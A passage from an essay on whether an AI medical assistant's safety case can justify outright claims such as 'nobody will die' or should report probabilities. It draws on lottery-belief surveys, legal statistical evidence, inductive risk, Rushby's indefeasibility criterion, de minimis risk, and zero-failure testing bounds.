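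The assistant could resemble either case. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a fatal dose is a rare result of the same process that usually produces safe ones, each conversation is like a lottery ticket. But suppose the assistant copies every dose from a table that pharmacists have checked. A wrong dose would then need explaining, and the ten million harmless conversations would be evidence that the copying works. So whether the same record supports an outright claim can depend on whether the company understands why the harm does not occur. Smith himself calls it a delicate question which everyday beliefs depend on ruling out something merely unlikely.

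### What people say about lottery beliefs

Many philosophers deny that someone can know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost. Smith goes further and denies that the odds alone can even justify believing it. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, tested both ideas on the public in two online surveys, with 437 valid participants in all.

In the first survey, Harry's ticket had a 1 in 14 million chance of winning, and he believed it had lost. Participants judged whether he was justified on three different grounds and said how confident they were in their answer.

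| Harry's ground | Said he was justified | Of these, totally confident |
|---|---|---|
| The odds alone | 83% | 44% |
| He saw the winning numbers on the news | 96% | 85% |
| He saw them on the news, but also heard that announcers misread them once in a million times | 89% | 52% |

People were more willing to accept a claim based on the news than one based on the odds. Hearing about the announcers' tiny error rate made them less willing to accept the news, but the story also described a real blunder, which may have contributed to this effect. The difference between the first and third grounds was only marginally significant.

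Some philosophers suspected that people who call Harry justified in believing he has lost really mean that he can believe he has *very likely* lost. To test this, the researchers asked some participants about "very likely lost" before asking about "lost". If people had been confusing the two, this order should have made them stricter about the second question. This group called the outright belief justified in 88% of their answers, compared with 90% for the other participants, which was not a significant difference.

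The second survey also asked about knowledge and used only cases where the ticket had lost. Participants said that Harry was justified in his belief in 90% of answers, but they said that he knew in only 19%. When his chance of winning fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10^80, the share who called him justified rose from 82% to 97%, while the share who said he knew barely changed, from 14% to 17%.

So most people agree with Williamson and Hawthorne about knowledge but disagree with Smith about justified belief. Ebert and colleagues reply that a clash with public opinion does not by itself refute a philosophical theory. In *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, Aidan McGlynn also disagrees with Smith, arguing that a belief is justified when the evidence makes it likely enough, and that this gives a plausible account of lottery cases. For a safety case, the surveys suggest that it matters a great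 deal how readers understand an outright claim. If they take "Nobody will die" to mean that the company knows this, they may feel misled on learning that it had only statistics, even very good ones.

### Statistical evidence in court

Courts face a similar problem when the evidence against a defendant is only statistical. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, describe two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is about 70% reliable identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the witness's testimony but are reluctant to find against the company on its market share, though the probability that its bus caused the harm is about the same in both versions.

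Mock jurors are also reluctant to rely on statistics alone, though less so when the probability is higher. Ebert and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which 30% of mock jurors found a defendant liable when statistics alone made liability 80% likely, and 63% did when statistics made it 99.9% likely.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that courts want evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did, which is close to Nelkin's later view of lotteries. Enoch and colleagues appeal instead to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it if it had been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same. Enoch and Fisher use this in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* (2015) to explain why courts often distrust statistics even when they are as probative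 as evidence about the individual. But a belief can seem reasonable without being sensitive, as Bob's belief that he lost does when the announcer hallucinates and Bob has really won.

Even if sensitivity explains the reluctance, it may not justify it. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, the same three philosophers call the idea that courts should value knowledge for its own sake "knowledge-fetishism". Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, likewise doubt that theories of knowledge should determine legal policy. In their 2012 paper, Enoch and colleagues defend the reluctance partly on grounds of incentives. If courts went by market share, employing careful drivers would not make the Blue Bus Company less likely to lose a case. A regulator would create the same problem if it approved medical assistants on the industry's average record, but not if it went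 by each assistant's own record.

Trials and safety cases differ in other ways. A trial is usually about one past event, and the defendant can object that other people's behaviour does not show what he did. A safety case is about many future uses, and the people who might die have an interest in how many deaths there will be. A court also has to find for one side, whereas a regulator can allow a small pilot and reconsider in six months.

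Test results can also be sensitive in a way that market share is not. Suppose the company tests 100,000 conversations and none is fatal. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the company would almost certainly have seen a death, since the chance of seeing none would be about e^(−100). Its belief that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is therefore sensitive, but its belief that a particular future conversation will be harmless is not, because the tests would have gone the same way whatever happened in that conversation. On this account, statistics can support an outright claim about the rate more easily than one about a single use.

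### A notion of risk without probabilities

*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) applies the idea of normality to risk. It begins with two cases from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, each involving a hidden bomb that will kill many people if it explodes. The first bomb explodes if six particular numbers come up in the next lottery. The second explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by a huge distance, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish in her next speech. Pritchard stipulates that each bomb has a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding, but he thinks the first is clearly riskier because it could easily go off.

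When the researchers put these cases to 105 people, 55 preferred to face the second bomb, 17 preferred the first, and 33 had no preference. But most judged the risks equal, and only about a third thought the first bomb was riskier.

Pritchard's explanation is that an event is riskier the more closely a world in which it happens could resemble the actual world. Ebert and colleagues object that nothing resembles the actual world more than itself. If a wall does contain asbestos, the risk that it does is then as high as possible, and nobody can correctly call the risk low without assuming that there is no asbestos. A safety assessor could hardly use this notion of risk. Ebert and colleagues instead propose normic risk, which increases with the normality of the most normal worlds in which the event happens. The first bomb is still riskier on this account, but assessors do not have to settle beforehand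 whether the harm will occur.

Normic risk also makes sense of checklist reasoning. Someone might reason that they will be late only if the car breaks down or there is a traffic jam, that each risk is low, and that the risk of being late is therefore low. Courts do something similar when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt of each element of theft separately. This reasoning is invalid if risk is probability, because small probabilities add up. But the normic risk of "A or B" is the higher of the two normic risks. If an assessor lists 300 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of occurring, the probability that at least one occurs is about 95%, but the normic risk of the whole list is no higher than that of the hazard with the highest normic risk.

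Ebert and colleagues describe another difficulty with normic risk. A third bomb explodes if six numbers come up in a larger lottery, with odds of about one in a billion. Its normic risk is the same as the first bomb's, since neither result would need a special explanation, although the first bomb is about seventy times as likely to explode. They accept that normic risk does not provide everything people want from a notion of risk. They suggest keeping the probabilistic notion as well, but leave the question of which to use in a given situation for later work.

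### Improbable beliefs and expected deaths

Normic support can favour a claim that is probably false. Smith imagines inviting fifty guests to dinner, who all say they will come. Each reply normically supports the belief that the guest will attend, since an absence would have some explanation, such as a cold or a car accident. Normic support carries over to conjunctions, so the replies together normically support the belief that all fifty will come. If each guest is 90% likely to come, independently of the rest, the chance that all fifty come is about one in two hundred. Similarly, 300 well-supported subclaims of a safety case could normically support their conjunction, even when the chance that all are true is only 4.9%.

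Smith considers two replies. The first is a hybrid view, on which a justified belief needs both normic support and a high enough probability. He finds this view attractive in many ways, although it gives up closure. On the second, more radical view, the host may believe that everyone will come. Smith points out that it would be odd to say that Chuck will come, that Barbara will come and so on for every guest, and then refuse to say that everyone will. A host who was worried about car accidents would already be saying "Chuck will probably come". That seems fair for dinner guests, but I would expect readers of a safety case to rely on its conclusion, and a conclusion with a 4.9% chance of being properly supported is a poor one to rely on.

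The theory also has trouble with long runs of luck. Suppose Sue buys one ticket every year in a lottery with a hundred tickets. Many people feel they can know that she will not win fifty years running, but not that she will lose a single lottery with 10^100 tickets, though the odds are the same. Smith attributes this to a bias against outcomes with a pattern, and thinks the feeling fades once people see fifty wins as one of 10^100 equally likely results. If that is right, an assistant that kills one user in 1,000 could also pass 100,000 tests by luck, with no special explanation needed. The tests would then not justify outright belief even in the rate claim. Smith writes in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* that a related puzzle about flipping 100 fair coins has no obvious solution and that every theory of justification will have to face it.

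For safety, the most important objection is that the death rate matters whether or not each death has an explanation. Suppose one group of clinics lets the assistant issue prescriptions, and its record suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death at each clinic this year. A second group blocks the assistant from prescribing, but the block is faulty at one clinic in 100, and a faulty block leads to a death one time in ten, so the chance of a death at each clinic is 1 in 1,000. If the first group has only statistics to go on, normic support favours the claim "Nobody will die here" at clinics in the second group over the same claim at clinics in the first, even though a death is ten times as likely in the second. With 10,000 clinics in each group, about one clinic in the first would have a death, and about ten in the second.

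Defenders can reply that normic support concerns what people may believe, and that people can still use probabilities to decide what to do. Smith allows that evidence can justify a very high estimate of a claim's probability without justifying belief in the claim. A regulator could therefore prefer the first group of clinics while refusing to let them assert that nobody will die. On the hybrid view, the regulator could also stop the second group from asserting this if a 1 in 1,000 chance was too high. Explanations also have some practical value, because a clinic that finds a faulty block can repair it, but this helps future patients only if the repairs reduce deaths.

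## Whether experts should assert safety or report probabilities

A regulator who wants to decide by probabilities usually has to get them from the company's own experts. In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about whether experts should supply anything more than probabilities. Richard Rudner thought that scientists cannot avoid accepting or rejecting claims as well, but Jeffrey disagreed.

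### How sure is sure enough

Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about it in those terms.

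In the reconstruction by Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, a scientist accepts a hypothesis exactly when they can assign it a probability and decide that this probability is high enough. Some simple arithmetic shows where the value judgment comes in. Let p be the probability that the medical assistant is safe enough to release, C the cost of releasing it if it is not, and B the cost of withholding it if it is. Releasing it has the lower expected cost when

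(1 − p) × C < p × B, or p > C / (B + C).

If a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the company needs to be 95% sure the assistant is safe before releasing it, and if it is 999 times as bad, 99.9% sure. A company that uses a 95% threshold has therefore taken a position on how to weigh deaths against the good the assistant could do, even if no one there has thought about it. Rudner wanted scientists to make such judgments openly, because unconscious ones escape scientific control.

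### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the consequences of a mistake matter, and concluded from this that scientists should not accept hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus does not specify who will receive it. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be very sure of it, while a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys can be less sure. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, the decision will be wrong for one of them. If the scientist always used the strictest standard, the vet would have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

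Jeffrey proposes that the scientist give both of them the same probability and let each decide what to do. For each action, they can multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results, then choose the action with the highest total. He gives the example of a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, trying the ice scores 4 − 1 = 3, and staying off it scores 0. If the soaking were ten times as bad, trying the ice would score 4 − 10 = −6, and the skater should stay off, although the ice is just as likely to hold.

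The medical assistant could present the same conflict. Suppose the company is 97% sure that the rate of fatal advice is below one in a million. A regulator may require 95% confidence for a daytime helpline with nurses on call, and a hospital may require 99% before using the assistant overnight without nurses. If the company reports its 97% confidence, both can check whether their requirement is met, but the hospital cannot do so if the company says only that the rate is below one in a million.

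This objection applies less to a safety case than to a scientific law, because a safety case specifies the use it covers. Jeffrey noted that the intended use is often clear from context in industrial quality control, and he allowed the scientist to make a separate decision for each use. A company could therefore assert that the assistant is safe enough for the helpline and make no claim about the overnight service. The conflict returns if the hospital assumes that the assertion also covers the overnight service.

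Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It required a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and even with one, the calculations would be hard in practice. It also looked nothing like ordinary science, where physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

### Whether a reported probability is also an assertion

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, namely that its probability is p, which also requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He still considered this one of the strongest objections to his view and conceded that the difficulties might defeat it, though he thought they could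 not save Rudner's view.

"The rate is below one in a million" is a plain assertion about the world, even though it contains a number, so Rudner's argument applies to it in full. If the true rate is one in 100,000, about a thousand people will die in a year, when the company led the regulator to expect at most a hundred. The company has to decide how much evidence justifies taking the risk of being wrong.

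The statement "It is 97% probable that the rate is below one in a million" is closer to what Jeffrey wanted. But whoever calculated the 97% probably assumed that the doctors who graded the answers could recognise dangerous advice, and that the test questions resembled real ones. Someone also decided when to stop looking for further problems. Those decisions should depend on the stakes, so Rudner is right that value judgments remain.

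The company's values still influence the safety case when it reports a probability, but they do less damage than when it asserts safety. If the company reports 97% when it should have reported 96%, neither the regulator nor the hospital would decide differently. If it simply asserts the safety claim, the hospital cannot discover that its own standard is unmet. Reporting a probability leaves the largest judgment, how much doubt to tolerate, to the people who bear the consequences.

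Dressel argues in *Inductive risk* that the problem does not show that even a perfect scientist must make value judgments of this kind. Dressel considers an idealised scientist who reasons by Bayesian probability and could have a credence without settling on a method for calculating it. Real assessors, however, have deadlines and budgets, so they stop work before they have followed up every doubt.

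### Believing a claim and acting on it

In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), Isaac Levi argued that scientists can accept a hypothesis as true without being ready to act on it. They accept it by the standards of inquiry, which include some degree of caution, and whether anyone should rely on it for a particular purpose is a separate decision. A pharmacist on the company's team could conclude that the assistant copies doses correctly and still refuse to let it prescribe opioids.

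Reporting probabilities works well for many of the subclaims in a safety case, such as "the doctors recognised 98% of the dangerous answers we planted", but less well for the top-level claim that the assistant is acceptably safe for a given use. That claim is meant to support a decision about release, and what counts as acceptable already depends on which harms people are willing to tolerate.

L. Jonathan Cohen drew a related distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, which people cannot do at will. Accepting something means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, which people can choose to do. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the defence without believing it.

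If a premise is accepted only for a particular purpose, the vet can accept that the vaccine is free of live virus when treating monkeys while the doctor refuses to accept it when treating children, even though both consider it equally probable. The company could accept that no conversation will be fatal when it decides how many servers to buy, since one death would hardly affect the number it needs. It should not use the same premise to decide how much to set aside for compensation.

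An outright claim in a safety case does not show whether the company believes it or has only adopted it as a working assumption. Most readers would take "The assistant will not give fatal advice" to express a belief. A company that is only assuming this for a three-month pilot needs to write that down and state when the assumption will lapse.

### Safety claims as fallible knowledge

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, hold that a safety claim backed by a proper safety case expresses knowledge, not just a working assumption. This knowledge is fallible, since a well-justified claim can still turn out to be false. They define knowledge in the traditional way, as justified true belief, but add that the justification must come from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Reading and understanding safety test results could be such a process.

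They think infallible knowledge about AI systems is out of reach. Developers cannot fully specify what a system should do, and even when they can see every connection in a neural network, they may not understand why it gave a particular answer. The same model may also serve very different people in different places. In one of their examples, a system that predicts when patients are ready to come off a ventilator might work well at the London hospital whose records it was trained on but make systematic mistakes in Tokyo.

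Kaas and Habli answer the worry about values by separating the question of how strong a lift's cables need to be, which depends on values, from the factual question of whether they are that strong. They argue that the value judgments have already gone into the requirements by the time someone claims that the lift is safe. Rudner would object that somebody still has to decide whether the tests show that the cables are strong enough. Kaas and Habli partly concede this in a footnote, noting that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence meets a requirement.

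One proposal for communicating safety claims is to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what they have adequate evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear. In one imagined conversation, a patient asks how a doctor can be sure the ventilator system will predict correctly. The doctor mentions that there are always risks, then says she is confident it will.

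Kaas and Habli consider this a good answer for a patient without technical training. But elsewhere they imagine a developer citing an AUC of 0.94 for such a system, which means that, given one patient who is ready and one who is not, it will rank the ready patient higher 94% of the time. The system can therefore make mistakes, and a patient who is about to come off a ventilator may want to know how often. By Grice's own maxims, the doctor should arguably give the error rate, which can be put in plain words ("it gets about one patient in twenty wrong").

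### The stopped clock and indefeasible justification

*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) sets a more demanding standard. (An assurance case is a safety case broadened to cover other properties, such as security.) Rushby begins with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Although looking at a clock is normally a good way to tell the time, it seems wrong to say that Alice knows the time.

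Alice had bad luck, because the clock had stopped, and then good luck, because she looked at it when it happened to show the correct time. A safety case can go wrong in the same way. The medical assistant might pass its tests because the graders overlooked every dangerous answer about insulin, and then harm no one because a pharmacy happened to catch the errors. The company's claim that nobody would die would then be true, but only by luck.

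Many philosophers respond by requiring that the justification have no defeaters. A defeater is information that would remove a person's justification if they accepted it. For Alice, "the clock has stopped" is a defeater. But defeaters can themselves be defeated. Suppose someone sees Tom steal a library book, while Tom's mother is telling people that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her statement casts doubt on whether the witness saw Tom, but learning that she has dementia and Tom has no brother removes that doubt.

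Rushby leaves the resulting puzzles to philosophers, since a safety engineer has no interest in badly justified beliefs that happen to be true. He asks developers to deal with doubts so thoroughly that they cannot imagine new information that would change their conclusion. He also wants each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. If they only made it likely, he argues, the step would be open to a defeater, a reason to doubt the argument.

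Rushby raises two objections to his own criterion. One is that developers could spend a great deal of time on possible defeaters that turn out not to matter. He replies that if a case is indefeasible, its developers can quickly dismiss most new challenges for reasons they have already recorded. But this describes a finished case, and most of the work goes into finishing it.

The other objection is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby thinks the demand is valuable because it is so hard to meet. People who argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each hazard on a list must separately claim that the list is complete, and support that claim with evidence about how they searched for hazards, how carefully they did it and how well the method has worked before. Reviewers can examine that evidence, whereas an argument that only "strongly suggests" its conclusion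 leaves the doubt unstated.

Even a very good search for hazards may miss one, and Rushby accepts that someone must judge whether the evidence passes a threshold. He also thinks current methods depend on developers being able to list the possibilities in advance. That is feasible for a conventional aircraft, but harder for systems that learn from data and operate in unpredictable surroundings. He suggests gathering some of the evidence for these systems while they are running. A company that does so can hardly claim before release that no new information would change its mind.

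### Lottery beliefs under both accounts

Kaas and Habli's account has trouble with beliefs based only on odds, such as the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. Suppose the rate of fatal advice is 1 in 10 million, and an assessor believes of every conversation that it will be harmless. Such beliefs are right 9,999,999 times in 10 million, which is far more reliable than reading test results. If knowledge requires only a true belief from a reliable process, the assessor knows that each harmless conversation will be harmless. But few people would call a belief knowledge if it rested on the odds alone, as Ebert and colleagues found in surveys about lottery tickets. An assessor who combines these beliefs will also believe that nobody will die this year, when about ten people probably will.

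Kaas and Habli could reply that the process is unreliable when someone combines so many beliefs. This is sensible, but it requires assessors to track probabilities to find out which conclusions they know. They also need to know how reliable their process is, and for rare harms from a new kind of AI system, there may be too few earlier safety cases to tell.

Rushby's approach does better at first. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask not only whether the evidence makes a claim probable, but also whether it distinguishes the claim from its negation. One measure they recommend is

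(P(e given c) − P(e given not-c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not-c)),

where c is the claim and e the evidence. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. They apply it to a procedure for judging test results that developers had checked only on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, the old check could have come out the same whether or not the procedure works now, so it counts for nothing.

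In a lottery, the measure matches common sense. The odds are the same whether ticket 1 wins or loses, so they have a weight of 0 as evidence that it lost. Suppose a newspaper always prints a winning number other than 1 when ticket 1 has lost, but does so only 1% of the time when it has won. Its report then has a weight of (1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.98. The measure gives the report more weight than the odds without needing a theory of what is normal.

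Test results are different, because testers do not know the rate beforehand. Suppose the company thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, and then sees 100,000 harmless test conversations. If the next conversation were fatal, the rate would almost certainly be the higher one, and 100,000 harmless tests would be nearly impossible. The tests are therefore excellent evidence that the next conversation will be harmless, with a weight above 0.99. They are equally good evidence for each of the other 100 million conversations in the year.

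Rushby treats claims as premises once their evidence passes the threshold, and lets developers reason deductively from them. A developer who did this with all 100 million claims would conclude that the whole year will be harmless, which is almost certainly false at a rate of 1 in 10 million. Checking whether the argument is sound would not block this conclusion, but Rushby also cites a rule that does, which is to add up the doubts in the premises. Here they add up to 100 million × 1 in 10 million = 10, so the rule provides no assurance that the year will be harmless.

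A strict reading of indefeasibility would also stop the company from asserting that any given conversation will be harmless, because the company can easily imagine learning that the conversation was fatal. But it can just as easily imagine learning that its graders were incompetent, so the same reading would let it assert almost nothing. To avoid this, Rushby distinguishes "noetic" defeaters, which show that something is wrong with the evidence itself, from "graduated" ones, which show only that there is not enough of it. Developers must eliminate noetic defeaters, such as having tested the wrong version of the software, but they only have to manage graduated ones, for instance by testing more.

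A fatal conversation that a sound test programme missed would seem to be a graduated defeater, which again requires a threshold and so raises the lottery problem again. The criterion is therefore much more useful for exposing a faulty test than for deciding what a company can justifiably say about a rare harm after a good one. Rushby supplements the criterion by attaching a probability to the finished judgment, such as 90% confidence that software with a sound case has no faults, and combining this with a record of failure-free operation.

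### Treating tiny risks as zero

An outright claim can also be justified by the de minimis principle, which permits people to treat a sufficiently small risk as if it were zero. People routinely ignore the risk of being hit by falling aircraft parts, for example, and anyone who tried to take every such risk into account would never leave the house. If a company could ignore risks below 1 in a million, and its medical assistant caused harm in 1 in 10 million conversations, it could tell each user that the conversation will not harm them.

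Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), argue that any such threshold will either let people ignore risks that they should not ignore, including the certain death of a person, or require more information and computational ability than ordinary people have. The medical assistant illustrates the first problem. The risk from each conversation is below the threshold, so the company would ignore all 100 million conversations, even though together they are expected to cause about ten deaths.

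One repair is to apply the threshold to all the conversations together, but someone then has to decide how much to include. The company could count one day's conversations, which have under a 3% chance of causing a death, or a year's, which are almost certain to cause one. It could also include its other products, or its competitors' assistants. Including more makes the total risk less likely to fall below any threshold and harder for a single company to calculate. Jeffrey's method of multiplying values by probabilities avoids the problem, because ten expected deaths remain ten however one groups the conversations.

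In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith tries to save the de minimis principle by applying it to normic risk, which does not add up the way probability does. Many negligible risks are then still negligible when combined, but the risk of a lottery win is never negligible, however large the lottery.

But this makes it possible to ignore harms that are quite likely. At the clinics with the faulty prescription blocks, a death needed an explanation even though it was ten times as probable as at the others. A company that treated such deaths as negligible would be following Smith's version of the principle and still expect people to die. The company could reasonably use the principle to decide which hazards to investigate first, but I doubt a regulator would accept it as a reason to leave deaths out of the total.

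### Probabilities without a basis

Probabilities are no help to a regulator if nobody has grounds for them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is the situation with estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They describe three ways in which a forecaster could justify such a number:

- Forecasters can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. But nothing resembles human extinction from AI closely enough.
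- They can calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids, since physics and thousands of small impacts allow estimates of the frequency of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI and how people will govern it.
- They can rely on judgment and point to a good record. But a good record of predicting elections does not show that someone can predict extinction.

Without any of these, estimates vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with excellent track records was 0.38%.

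A forecaster's record is weak evidence of how well they judge rare events. If one forecaster reports the true probability of every event, and another also knows the true probabilities but never reports anything below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million, it takes a huge number of forecasts to tell reliably that the first is better. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million using one common scoring method and about a trillion using another. The same problem faces anyone who claims to be good at judging one-in-a-million risks from AI products.

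Once people are using the medical assistant, the company may be able to check its estimate. A rate of 1 in 10 million would mean about ten deaths in the first year, which the company could compare with the actual number if investigators can identify the deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for harms that would happen at most once. They object to using such forecasts in public policy, where governments owe people reasons for restricting their freedom. They don't object to companies using them privately, but a safety case for a regulator has to meet the public standard.

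A company with no grounds for saying that the probability of a harm is "less than one in ten million" usually has no grounds for the stronger claim that it will "never" happen, so being unable to support a probability is not a reason to make an outright claim instead. The exception is when the company can explain why the harm cannot happen, for example because the assistant has no connection to the prescribing system. A lack of evidence also does not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can forecast such things.

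### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting how much one does not know alongside any probability. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? | 1/6 | One side definitely has a star |
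| How plausible is a star? | 4/6 | Only two sides definitely have none |
| What is the probability of a star? | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |

In evidence theory, the branch of mathematics that Lohn draws on, the first answer is the "Belief" in a star and the second its "Plausibility". (This use of "Belief" differs from outright belief.) The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance and disappears once all the sides are visible.

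Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers adding up to 1, for their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, so an expert who puts it at 25% could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. An expert who gives the first set claims to know everything relevant, while one who gives the second claims to know almost nothing.

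The difference matters for a safety case because the developer has to show that the system is safe. The first expert's evidence supports safety to a degree of 0.75, and the second's to a degree of only 0.003. A regulator who saw only "25%" could not tell the two apart. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

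Combining several experts' answers is harder. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, one standard rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility that are both 0.042. Another rule, which treats their disagreement as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that no rule is best for every case, that some can produce paradoxical results, and that these numbers, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify something unknowable.

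A regulator who receives a range from 0.03 to 0.32 also needs a way to decide. Jeffrey discussed the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which selects the option with the smallest maximum risk. He thought the rule too pessimistic as a general policy, since it amounts to assuming that conditions will be the worst possible for whatever option you choose. He allowed that such caution is sometimes wise, but he had no account of when.

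### How readers understand statements of uncertainty

Even a well-founded probability is of little use if readers misunderstand it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines the words it uses for probabilities. For example, "very likely" means more than 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries understand these words. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. Some saw only the probability words, and others also saw a numerical range next to each one.

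People tended to interpret the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they gave "very likely" too low a probability and "very unlikely" too high a one. Adding the numerical ranges brought their estimates closer to the official meanings, and this pattern was similar across countries and languages. This counts against using a phrase like "very unlikely to cause a death" in a safety case without giving a figure. If the company means 1 in 10 million and a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 15%, the reader's estimate will be more than a million times too high.

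Companies may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, one of them on the BBC News website, with a total of 5,780 participants. The researchers gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, rather than as a numerical range.

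This suggests that a company could report "between 5 and 18 deaths a year" without losing much trust, though people may react differently to an estimate of deaths from a product than to an unemployment figure. Neither study tested probabilities as small as one in a million. People can also disagree about whether a stated probability is low. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They considered that figure about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

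## What harm-free tests and operation can show

A figure such as "below one in a million" can come from simple counting. The company behind the medical assistant has it hold many conversations, and doctors check them and find none that would have led to a death. The upper limit this puts on the rate of such conversations depends mainly on how many were checked.

### The zero-failure bound

At a fatal rate of p, the chance that n independent conversations are all harmless is again (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). The company can work out which rate would make such a clean record a 5% fluke:

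e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

A harmless record is less likely when the rate of harm is higher. Statisticians therefore treat n harmless trials as evidence, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

| Rate claim | Harmless conversations needed | Time at 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 11 days |
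| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 110 days |
| Below 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 300 years |

Checking even 3 million conversations before release is expensive. If a doctor needs five minutes for each, the work takes 250,000 hours, or about 140 years full-time. After release, the conversations cost the company nothing extra, but the people having them bear the risk that the company is measuring.

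One death in n conversations raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need 4.7 million conversations in total to support a rate below one in a million. It cannot discard the earlier conversations and restart the count, because even at a rate of exactly one in a million, about one attempt in twenty reaches 3 million harmless conversations by luck. A company that restarted after each death would eventually get such a run.

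However large n is, 3/n stays above zero, so a clean record cannot by itself rule out a death in the next conversation.

### What "95% confidence" means

In this kind of statistics, "95% confidence" that a failure rate is below a bound describes the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. That is different from a 5% chance that the true rate is above the bound.

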